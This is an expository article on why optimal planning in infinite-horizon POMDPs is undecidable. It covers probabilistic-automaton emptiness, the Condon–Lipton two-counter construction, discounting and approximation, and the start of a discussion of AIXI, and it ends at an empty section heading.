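# The undecidability of infinite-horizon POMDP planning and what it implies for optimal agents

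## Planning with hidden state, and how hard it is over a fixed number of steps

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, operations researchers developed it over the following decades, and engineers have since applied it to problems such as robot navigation and aircraft collision avoidance. The planner knows exactly how the world works but not what state it is in, and must find the best way to act. If the number of steps is known in advance, a computer can always find the answer, though it may not do so in a reasonable time. If there is no final step, no algorithm can answer even a yes-or-no version of the planning question in every case, as Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999.

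### The model

The POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four components: a finite set of states S; a finite set of actions A; a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state at every step.

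A POMDP adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent sees o but not s′. If the observation always identifies the state, the POMDP is just an MDP. A POMDP whose observations carry no information is called blind, and a plan for it is a sequence of actions.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. A policy's quality depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which reward counts. Over a finite horizon, the agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards. Over an infinite horizon that sum may diverge, so researchers usually multiply reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, this is equivalent to assuming that the process stops after each step with probability 1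 − γ. Another option is to use the long-run average reward per step. The optimal value of a problem is the least upper bound on the expected reward that policies can achieve.

Complexity theory is easiest to apply to yes-or-no questions. The natural one here is the threshold problem, which is to decide whether a given POMDP has a policy whose expected reward is above a given number. Over a finite horizon, if the probabilities and rewards are fractions, the optimal value is a fraction too, and anyone who can compute it can solve the threshold problem by comparing two fractions. Exact planning is therefore at least as hard as the threshold problem.

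Policies that depend on whole histories are unwieldy, since histories grow without end. The standard remedy is the belief state, the agent's probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has done and seen. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent needs to remember only its belief state, because nothing else about its past would improve its predictions or its expected reward. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs, even when the world has only two states.

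### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate all this with a problem that is now a standard example. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, losing 1 each time, and what it hears indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

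The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Opening a door now has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening is much better. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief rises to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door still has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door to about 6.7. If the second growl had come from the right, it would have cancelled the first and returned the belief to 0.5.

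The agent's best action also depends on how many steps remain. On the last step, it should open a door if its belief in either state exceeds 0.9, and otherwise listen. With two steps left, it should listen however sure it is and wait until the last step to open a door, because opening one now would reset the problem and leave it ignorant for the final step. With four steps left, opening a door immediately becomes worthwhile for some beliefs.

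One can compute such policies in general by writing each as a policy tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each possible observation, another action at the end of each branch, and so on down to the last step. With two observations, a tree for t steps has 2ᵗ − 1 nodes. The tiger problem has three actions, so it has 27 possible trees for two steps and 14,348,907 for four.

The expected reward of any one tree is an average over hidden states, weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The value function, which gives the best achievable expected reward for each starting belief, is the maximum of these linear functions. It is therefore convex and consists of finitely many linear pieces. For the last step of the tiger problem there are three pieces, one for each action, and they meet at beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9. For two steps there are five pieces, so only five of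 the 27 trees are needed, and an algorithm that discards the others early can save a lot of work. There is no guarantee that so few trees will be needed in other problems.

### Decidability and the complexity classes

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm halts with the right answer to every question in the class, and undecidable if no algorithm does. The classic undecidable class is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text, and then loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that it stops, and stops if H outputs that it loops. H is wrong in both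 cases, so no such program exists.

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of questions. For any single question, some trivial program prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which program it is.

Planning over a finite horizon is decidable, because there are finitely many policy trees and a computer can evaluate them all and compare the best with the threshold. The remaining difficulty is the time and memory required, and complexity theorists classify problems by how these grow with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some polynomial in the input length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it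 takes.

P is contained in NP, and NP is contained in PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that an efficient algorithm can translate any question of the other problem into a question of this one with the same answer. Complete problems are the hardest in their class, because an efficient algorithm for one would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class.

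Whether P and NP differ remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe they do. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow shares that belief in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

Many hardness results rested on the conjecture that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as 2 to a power of order n log log n/√(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. This is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so NP-completeness now suggests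 somewhat less difficulty than it did before.

### The results of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis placed the main planning problems in these classes in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). They note that polynomial-time methods already existed for MDPs with a finite horizon, an infinite discounted horizon, and an infinite horizon judged by average cost. (They minimize cost, which is the same as maximizing reward with the sign reversed.) They showed that all three versions are P-complete, so using many processors in parallel would most likely not speed up the solution dramatically. When the outcomes of actions are certain, however, parallel algorithms solve all three versions very fast.

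Hidden state makes planning much harder. When the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete. It is in PSPACE because a computer can work through the possible histories one branch at a time, keeping a running account of the best choices and erasing each branch before starting the next. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the memory does not.

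The harder half of the proof is a reduction from quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula is a string of quantifiers followed by a set of clauses. Each clause holds if at least one of its variables has the truth value specified for it. The formula is true if there is a value of x₁ such that for every value of x₂ there is a value of x₃, and so on, for which every clause holds. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. It resembles a game in which one player sets the "there is" variables and tries to make every clause hold, while an opponent sets the "for every" variables.

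The reduction turns each formula into a POMDP. The process first picks a clause uniformly at random, and the agent never learns which one. It then goes through the variables in order. The agent's action sets the value of each "there is" variable, while a fair coin flip, which the agent observes, sets the value of each "for every" variable. The hidden state records whether the chosen clause has come true, and if it is still false at the end, the agent incurs a penalty of 1. The horizon is 2n + 2, with two steps for each of the n variables, one for the initial draw and one for the final penalty check. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's *Erratum* substitutes this figure for a misprint in the original proof.

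If the formula is true, the agent can play the winning strategy, which satisfies every clause however the coins land, and incur zero cost. If the formula is false, every policy has some sequence of coin tosses that leaves a clause unsatisfied. With positive probability, that sequence occurs and the unsatisfied clause is the secret one, so the expected cost is above zero. The agent can therefore achieve an expected cost of zero exactly when the formula is true.

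For example, the two clauses "x or y" and "not x or not y" together require that x and y differ. If the quantifiers run "for every y there is an x", the formula is true: the agent sees the value the coin gives y, chooses the opposite value for x, and incurs no cost. If they run "there is an x such that for every y", the agent must choose x before the coin falls. The coin matches its choice half the time, making one clause fail, and the failed clause is the secret one in half of those cases, so the lowest possible expected cost is 1/4.

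The problem is hard only because the agent does not know which clause was picked at random, so a single course of action has to satisfy every clause. An agent that knew the clause would only have to satisfy that one, which is easy.

With no observations at all, the problem drops to NP-complete. A blind policy is a list of actions, one for each step, so it serves as a short proof that can be checked by carrying the belief forward and adding up the expected cost. A policy that reacts to observations may need a different action for each of exponentially many histories. The best blind plan is often much worse than the best plan that uses observations, and it is still hard to find. If the same reduction leaves out the "for every" variables, the agent has to satisfy an ordinary formula, and deciding whether it can is already NP-complete.

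Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that planning in advance most likely cannot avoid this difficulty, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose that a large computer could always prepare a table of polynomial size from which a small device, running a polynomial-time program, could read off each optimal action. A quantified formula would then be true exactly when there is a table such that, for every sequence of coin tosses, the program satisfies all the clauses. This statement has only two quantifiers, "there is" and "for every", however many alternating quantifiers the original formula had. All of PSPACE would therefore collapse into the class of questions with that form, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

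These results describe the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. For the tiger problem with a long discounted horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues found a simple optimal policy, which is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard twice more on one side than on the other. The agent needs only a small counter to follow it. When the signal is right 65% of the time instead of 85%, the required lead rises from two to five, so the counter must be larger. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general bound on how large such a controller might have to be relative to the size of the problem.

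The later *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies finite-horizon planning problems by the type of policy the agent may use and by how the problem is written down. The classes range from logarithmic space, where parallel computers can solve the problems quickly, to exponential space, where the problems are provably intractable. Given enough time and memory, an algorithm can solve even these.

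### The question left open

No such assurance was available for the infinite horizon. With discounting, one can compute the value function for one step, then two, then three, and get as close as one likes to the infinite-horizon function. In the tiger problem, the policy's structure becomes fixed at 56 steps, and by 105 steps successive value functions are indistinguishable at the computer's precision. In other problems, the number of linear pieces keeps growing with every step, and the infinite-horizon function has infinitely many. Kaelbling and colleagues thought an approximate solution was the best one could hope for in those problems.

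Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already run into this obstacle in the 1985 technical report that preceded their journal article. They doubted that any finite algorithm exists for the infinite-horizon problem, because the set of linear pieces that describes the value function generally becomes infinite. This was a good reason for doubt but not a proof, because the threshold problem concerns only the value at a single starting belief. An algorithm might be able to decide whether that value exceeds the threshold without computing the whole function, much as one can sum an infinite geometric series without adding up its terms. Whether any algorithm could do this for every POMDP remained open for fourteen years, until Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that none can.

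## The theorem and its proof

In July 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon presented *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* at an artificial intelligence conference. The paper is about an agent that wants to reach a goal but whose actions have uncertain effects. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem, whether any plan, however long, succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. It then extends this result to the threshold problem for infinite-horizon POMDPs under four criteria: discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward per step, and the avoidance of certain states.

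These criteria suit different tasks. In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) remark that discounting fits economic problems and processes that may stop at any moment, but that counting later rewards for less is hard to justify in many realistic AI problems. The task of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail whenever someone wants them has no last step, and some researchers prefer to judge such a robot by its average reward. Undiscounted total reward makes sense if something keeps the total bounded, for example if the agent can collect its goal reward only once.

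The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), covers the same four criteria and answers the question raised by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. The 1999 abstract extends the results to approximation problems without qualification. The 2003 abstract corrects this by limiting the extension to undiscounted objectives. The restriction is necessary because approximation is always possible with discounting.

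### Probabilistic finite automata

The proof starts from a simpler object than a POMDP. A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963, is a machine with finitely many states that reads a word one symbol at a time. After each symbol it moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a word if it is in one of them when the word ends. If π is the starting distribution, M₁, …, Mₘ are the matrices of transition probabilities for the word's symbols, and f is a vector with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the probability of acceptance is

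πᵀ M₁ M₂ … Mₘ f

Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, describes a three-state probabilistic automaton that reads words of 0s and 1s. At each symbol, the automaton stays in its starting state with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves permanently to the accepting state if the symbol is 1, or to a rejecting state if the symbol is 0. It accepts the word 101 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is the value of 0.101 as a binary fraction. It accepts 1, 11 and 111 with probabilities 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Longer strings of 1s bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, but no word is accepted with probability 1.

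The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given PFA accepts any word with probability above a given threshold. The name comes from formal language theory, where these words form the automaton's language and the question is whether that language is empty. The three-state automaton accepts such a word for every threshold below 1. For PFAs in general, the problem is undecidable for every fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

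### From words to plans

A PFA can be read as a planning problem. Its states are the hidden states of the world, its symbols are actions, and its accepting states are goals. The agent observes nothing, so the problem is a blind POMDP and a plan is a word. Some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above the threshold. So if no algorithm can solve the emptiness problem, none can solve the planning problem. The same goes for general POMDPs, which allow informative observations, since an algorithm for all POMDPs would have to solve the blind ones too.

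For an infinite horizon, suppose the agent never leaves a goal state once it has entered one. If it receives a reward of 1 on entry and nothing afterwards, its expected total reward is the probability that it ever reaches a goal. Its expected long-run average reward is that same probability if it instead receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in a goal state. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) uses the emptiness problem to show a related result, that no algorithm can decide whether some policy achieves a long-run average reward above 1/2 with probability 1.

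Blind planning over a fixed number of steps is only NP-complete, so the undecidability comes from having no limit on the length of the plan. A computer can try every plan of one step, then every plan of two steps, and so on, calculating each plan's exact probability of success. If a good enough plan exists, this search will find it. If none exists, the search will go on forever unless there is a known length at which it can stop. Boutilier and colleagues explain that classical planning, where every action has only one possible outcome, has such a limit. The search can stop after as many steps as there are states, because by then it has covered every state the agent could reach. When outcomes are random, the agent's belief state can keep changing without ever repeating, and there is no such simple stopping point.

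### Two routes to the emptiness result

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that PFA emptiness is undecidable. Most later work, including Fijalkow's article, credits the result to Azaria Paz, whose 1971 monograph reproduced the proof and acknowledged Nasu and Honda only in the notes at the end of a chapter. Rote (2024) traced this history in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* and found the misattribution almost everywhere.

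Nasu and Honda relied on Post's correspondence problem, another standard undecidable problem. Given a list of pairs of words, it asks whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, produces the same string when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined. Fijalkow sets out a short proof of this kind, which Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj published in 2010. An automaton reads a sequence of pairs. With probability 1/2 it runs the binary-fraction automaton on the joined first words, and otherwise it runs a version with acceptance and rejection swapped on the joined second words. If the two strings have the values x and y as binary fractions, the probability of acceptance is p = 1/2 + (x − y)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the strings match, apart from a technicality about final zeros. A larger automaton runs this one twice, independently, and accepts if the first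 run accepts and the second does not. Its probability of acceptance is p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 only if p = 1/2. An algorithm that could decide whether some input word reaches 1/4 could therefore solve Post's problem.

This proves undecidability, but the argument depends on exact equality. Two strings that differ only in a late digit give a probability slightly below 1/4, so the argument leaves open whether the planning problem becomes decidable when a small error is allowed.

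Anne Condon and Richard Lipton removed that hope in 1989 with an independent proof. Lipton had already announced the undecidability result that March in a technical report, *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs* (1989). *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (2005), a later manuscript of their conference paper, gives the full account. Condon and Lipton were studying interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier that has very little memory, and the result about automata was a by-product. For some years the proof was in print only as a sketch. According to Rote, the 2003 article by Madani and colleagues was among the first publications to give it in sufficient detail.

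### Writing a computation as a word

Condon and Lipton use an automaton with a fixed amount of memory to check the computation of a two-counter machine, which has unlimited memory. The two-counter machine has a finite set of control states and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number of any size. At each step it tests which counters are at zero. Based on the result and its current control state, it changes each counter by at most 1 and enters a new control state.

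Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can compute anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. A Turing machine's tape can serve as two stacks of symbols, one on each side of the reading head. Each stack can be stored as the digits of a number, using a spare counter to multiply and divide. A single counter can then hold the numbers a, b, c and d in the form 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ, with the second counter used for the arithmetic. The halting problem for two-counter machines that start with both counters at zero is therefore undecidable, like that for Turing machines.

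A run that halts can be written out as a word. For each moment of the run, one writes as many 0s as the first counter holds, as many 1s as the second counter holds, and then a symbol for the control state. Suppose a machine raises both counters in its first step, raises only the first counter in its second step, and then halts. Its run is

q₀ 01q₁ 001q₂ #

where q₂ is the halting state and # marks the end. An ordinary automaton, without any randomness, can check most of what makes such a word genuine: that it has the right format, that both counters start at zero, that the control states follow the machine's rules, and that the last one is the halting state. It cannot check that the counters change correctly. A false run in which the first counter leaps from a thousand to a million would pass all these checks, because an automaton with finitely many states cannot remember arbitrarily large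 numbers.

### Testing whether two counts agree

Here the random moves become useful. Condon and Lipton adapted a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds had devised in 1981, and Rote presents it as a contest between coins. Suppose the automaton reads i copies of the letter a followed by j copies of the letter b, and has to judge whether i = j. It flips four fair coins:

- a red coin, twice for every a;
- an orange coin, twice for every b;
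- a blue coin, once for every letter;
- a green coin, once for every letter.

For each coin, the automaton stores only whether it has ever come up tails. It also tracks the difference between i and j modulo 12, which takes 12 states. If the difference is not a multiple of 12, the outcome is "Different". If it is a multiple of 12, the outcome depends on the coins. It is "Different" if the red or the orange coin has come up heads every time and neither the blue nor the green coin has. It is "Same" if the blue or the green coin has come up heads every time and neither the red nor the orange coin has. Otherwise it is "Undecided", which nearly always happens.

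If i = j, the automaton flips all four coins the same number of times, so "Same" and "Different" are equally likely. With 10 a's and 22 b's, the difference is 12, which the first check does not detect. The automaton flips the red coin 20 times, the orange coin 44 times, and the blue and green coins 32 times each. The red coin comes up heads every time with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. The probability that the blue or the green coin does so is at most 2/2³² = 1/2³¹, about one in two billion. Excluding the cases in which a coin from each pair comes up all heads only increases the imbalance. "Different" is therefore at least 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as likely as "Same".

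The same bound holds for every pair of unequal counts. Unequal counts that pass the first check differ by at least 12, so the coin for the rarer letter is flipped at least 12 fewer times than the blue or green coin. It is therefore at least 2¹² times as likely as either of them to come up heads on every flip. The "Same" side has two coins, which halves the advantage to 2¹¹. The whole test needs little memory. A naive version takes 388 states, and Rote reduced this to 173.

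### From one test to a whole run

To check a full run, the automaton applies this test to each pair of successive values of each counter, adjusting by 1 where the machine's rules increase or decrease the counter. A run of m steps involves 2m tests, but only three have to be in progress at once, so a fixed number of states is enough. The automaton counts the run as correct if every test gives "Same" and as incorrect if every test gives "Different". It draws no conclusion from any other combination and moves on.

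For a genuine run, the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely, because "Same" and "Different" are equally likely in each test. For a false run, even one with a single wrong counter value, "Different" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "Same" in at least one test, and at least as likely in the others. The tests are independent, so their probabilities multiply, making "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" for the whole run.

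A single copy of the run almost never yields a verdict of either kind, so the input word has to repeat the run many times. The automaton accepts as soon as it reaches one verdict of "correct", and rejects if it reaches ten verdicts of "incorrect" first. It also rejects if the word ends before either happens, or if a copy fails one of the ordinary checks.

Suppose the two-counter machine halts, and the word consists of many copies of its genuine run. Each verdict is then equally likely to be "correct" or "incorrect". The automaton rejects only if ten verdicts in a row are "incorrect", which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or if the word runs out too early, which enough copies make arbitrarily unlikely. It therefore accepts with a probability above 0.99. Now suppose the machine never halts. There is then no genuine run, so every supposed run in every word contains a mistake, even if the mistake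 is in a different place each time. Each verdict is "incorrect" with a probability of at least 2,048/2,049, so the probability of ten in a row is at least about 0.995. The automaton therefore rejects every word with a probability of at least 0.99.

An algorithm for the emptiness problem could therefore decide whether any given two-counter machine halts. One would mechanically build the automaton for that machine, then use the algorithm to check whether the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem for two-counter machines, none can solve the emptiness problem.

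### The gap

The automaton built in the proof either accepts some word with a probability above 0.99 or accepts every word with a probability of at most 0.01. Changing the numbers 10 and 12 in the construction brings these bounds as close to 1 and 0 as one likes. For planning, this means that no algorithm can always tell whether the best achievable chance of success is nearly 1 or nearly 0, even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

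The gap applies to the best plan, not every plan. If the machine halts, a word with too few copies of the halting run may be accepted with probability around 1/2. Fijalkow proves a related result, that no algorithm can always tell automata whose optimal value is exactly 1 from those whose optimal value is at most 1/2. This holds even if the algorithm may give any answer, or never stop, on all other automata.

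Successful plans in these problems can be extraordinarily long. Rote estimates that the word needs roughly 5 × 4^(m²) copies of a halting run of m steps, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ copies for a run of ten steps. No computable function of the problem's size limits how long the shortest successful plan can be. If one did, a computer could try every plan up to that length and then stop, which would make the problem decidable.

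The difficulty is specific to finding the best plan. Condon and Lipton also studied the worst case, in which a blind sequence of actions makes reaching a final state as unlikely as possible. If every infinite sequence reaches that state with probability at least p, then for every sequence, the probability of having reached it comes close to p within a computable number of steps, though that number is doubly exponential in the number of states.

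### Choosing a first action

Whether a good plan exists is undecidable, and a short derivation from the gap shows that acting well is uncomputable too. The second result needs its own proof because an agent might be able to act well without knowing whether a good plan exists.

We can build the automaton for any two-counter machine and treat it as a blind planning problem in which success is worth 1 and failure 0. We then give the agent an irreversible first choice between entering this problem and taking a fair coin toss, which succeeds with probability 1/2. If the machine halts, entering is better because some plan succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, the coin toss is better because no plan succeeds with probability above 0.01. An algorithm that always picked the better option would therefore decide whether any two-counter machine halts, which no algorithm can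 do.

The argument applies to any algorithm that names the first action, even if it does not estimate the value of either option or produce the rest of the plan. It also rules out algorithms that are only approximately optimal. The wrong first action lowers the achievable value by at least 0.49 in both cases, so an algorithm that guaranteed a first action within 0.48 of the optimal value would always choose correctly. With a wider gap, the same holds for any margin below 1/2. Without discounting, then, even roughly optimal choice is uncomputable over the class of all POMDPs, though an agent can still do well in many of them.

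### A single small automaton

In Condon and Lipton's construction, each two-counter machine has its own automaton, and the number of states grows with the machine. Rote showed that emptiness is undecidable at a threshold of 1/4 even for one fixed automaton, with 11 states and 53 symbols, when only the starting distribution varies. The undecidability therefore does not depend on ever more complicated worlds. Rote's construction uses a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input, and the digits of the starting probabilities encode that input.

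In a follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), Rote reduced the number of states to seven, with a threshold of 1/7. As a planning problem, this is a world with seven hidden states in which the dynamics, actions and goal are fixed and known, and only the agent's initial belief varies. No algorithm can decide for every such belief whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above 1/7. These small automata are built from Post's correspondence problem and depend on exact comparisons with the threshold, so they lack the wide gap of Condon and Lipton's much larger ones.

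## Exact and approximate optimality, for planners and for AIXI

Discounting makes approximately optimal planning possible, but researchers took a few years to state this correctly. In 1999, Boutilier and colleagues, including Hanks, wrote that even near-optimal solutions to discounted POMDPs were undecidable. Madani and colleagues made the same overbroad claim, which they corrected in 2003. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk were more careful in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001). They cited the theorem for both discounted and average reward but used the probability gap to rule out approximation only for average reward.

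### Cutting off the tail

If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an agent can collect at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Rewards after the first N steps add at most 100 × 0.99ᴺ, which is just below 0.1 at N = 688. A computer can therefore find the best policy for the first 688 steps and let the agent act arbitrarily afterwards. No other policy can beat this one by more than 0.1, so it is ε-optimal for ε = 0.1. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound on the tail as γᴺ · max|r| / (1 − γ), where max|r| is the size of the largest reward or penalty.

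With a discount factor of 0.99, ten times the accuracy takes only another 229 steps. If the discount factor is 0.999, the agent has to plan 9,206 steps ahead to come within 0.1 of the optimal value. The number of steps grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so the method doesn't help with undiscounted problems.

The search is finite but impractical. With two possible observations, a single policy tree for 688 steps has 2⁶⁸⁸ − 1 nodes, more than 10²⁰⁷. Planners can avoid writing out whole trees, but planning over a fixed number of steps is still PSPACE-complete.

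### Why the exact question is still undecidable

The threshold problem remains undecidable with discounting, though the proof requires a new idea. Without discounting, if the agent receives a fixed reward only for reaching a goal, its expected reward determines its probability of success. Latha and colleagues point out that this fails with discounting, because the reward then also depends on when the agent reaches the goal. For example, a plan that is almost certain to succeed after a million steps has a far lower expected discounted reward than one that succeeds one time in ten after three steps.

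A payment that can be positive or negative gets round the difficulty. The following reduction is a reconstruction, and the one that Madani and colleagues published may differ. Take any PFA, treat it as a blind POMDP, and add an action called "stop". An agent that stops receives +1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and −1 if it is not, and nothing happens after that. If the agent stops after n symbols, having fed the automaton a word that it accepts with probability p, the expected discounted reward is

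γⁿ · (p − (1 − p)) = γⁿ · (2p − 1)

Delay moves this number closer to 0 but cannot change its sign. An agent that never stops receives 0. An agent that picks its plan at random gets an average of the values above, which cannot exceed the largest of them. The optimal value is therefore positive exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. An algorithm that could always decide whether the optimal value is positive would solve the emptiness problem.

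The argument applies only to deciding whether the optimal value strictly exceeds a threshold. The optimal value of a stop problem is always at least 0, since the agent can choose never to stop, so the reduction gives no information about deciding whether the value is at least a given number. Latha and colleagues list it as an open question whether an algorithm can do this for every discounted POMDP.

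The undecidability also extends to agents that care more about bad outcomes than average ones. One measure for such agents is conditional value-at-risk, the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If the agent receives 1 on reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, the worst half of its outcomes averages above 0 exactly when it reaches the goal with probability above 1/2. This holds however much discounting shrinks the reward, so no algorithm can decide for every discounted POMDP whether some policy makes this average positive.

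### Exact ties

Planning over longer and longer horizons gives the optimal value within an ever smaller margin of error. If the value differs from the threshold, the margin eventually becomes smaller than the difference, and the computer can stop with the right answer. It runs forever only if the value and the threshold are exactly equal. This happens in the stop problem whenever the underlying two-counter machine never halts, because the value is then exactly 0 and the computer can never rule out a tiny positive value.

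The same applies to choosing an action. A computer can estimate the value of each action more and more precisely, and if one action is better than the others, it will eventually identify that action. If the best two are exactly tied, the comparison never ends, although either action would be optimal.

A second reconstruction shows that no algorithm can always halt and name an exactly optimal first action, even if it may break ties however it likes. Suppose such an algorithm, C, exists. For any program x, one can build two stop problems, A and B. Problem A has a positive value if x prints the letter A when run on its own text, and is worth 0 otherwise. Problem B is the same with the letter B. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program x, uses C to choose between x's two problems, and prints the letter of the problem C did not choose. When D runs on its own text, the problem C did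 not choose has a positive value and the one it chose is worth 0, which contradicts the assumption that C always chooses optimally.

An algorithm that always halts must therefore sometimes pick a suboptimal action, but the loss can be made arbitrarily small. If the algorithm computes the value of each action to within ε/2 and picks the one with the highest estimate, that action's value is at most ε below the best.

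With discounting, the amounts at stake in the hard cases are tiny. By Rote's rough estimate, one copy of a halting run of m steps is judged "correct" with probability 1/4^(m²). For a run of three steps this is 1 in 262,144, so the agent has to feed in about 180,000 copies before the chance of acceptance passes 1/2. Even if each copy took only one step to read, a discount factor of 0.99 would by then have reduced a reward of 1 to less than 10⁻⁷⁹⁰, and an agent that never tried would lose less than that. Without discounting, the wrong first action in a choice between such a problem and a coin toss loses at least 0.49 out of a possible 1. For a planner that discounts and accepts some margin of error, however small, the theorem is no obstacle in principle, and the difficulty is the size of the search.

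### AIXI

The planners discussed so far know exactly how their world works. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has to learn this as well. It is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, not a program. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment ν whose percept probabilities some program can approximate from below. Each environment has a weight w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so every additional bit halves the weight. The agent's predictions come from the weighted mixture

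ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

where each term is the probability of the percepts given the actions. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, on the assumption that it will keep choosing in the same way. The history of actions and percepts does the job of a belief state. Hidden state needs no special treatment, since every POMDP with fractional probabilities is among the environments.

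The mixture adapts Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and which predicts a sequence by weighting all the programs that could have produced it. If the data come from a computable source, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. But no program can compute the mixture. One can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one that prints the data seen so far, which gives a rising series of lower bounds. There is no general way to find out which of the programs still running will print the data later, so nobody can tell how far the current bound is from the true value.

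AIXI could thus be incomputable because of what it has to learn or because of how it has to plan. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) separated these two sources by comparing AIXI with AIMU, an agent that has the same goal but already knows its computable environment. They mention the theorem of Madani, Hanks and Condon as background, but prove their own results with different constructions. In the next sentence, they describe the threshold problem for POMDPs as PSPACE-complete, which would make it decidable. That result concerns finite horizons, so it does not contradict the theorem.

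### Degrees of incomputability

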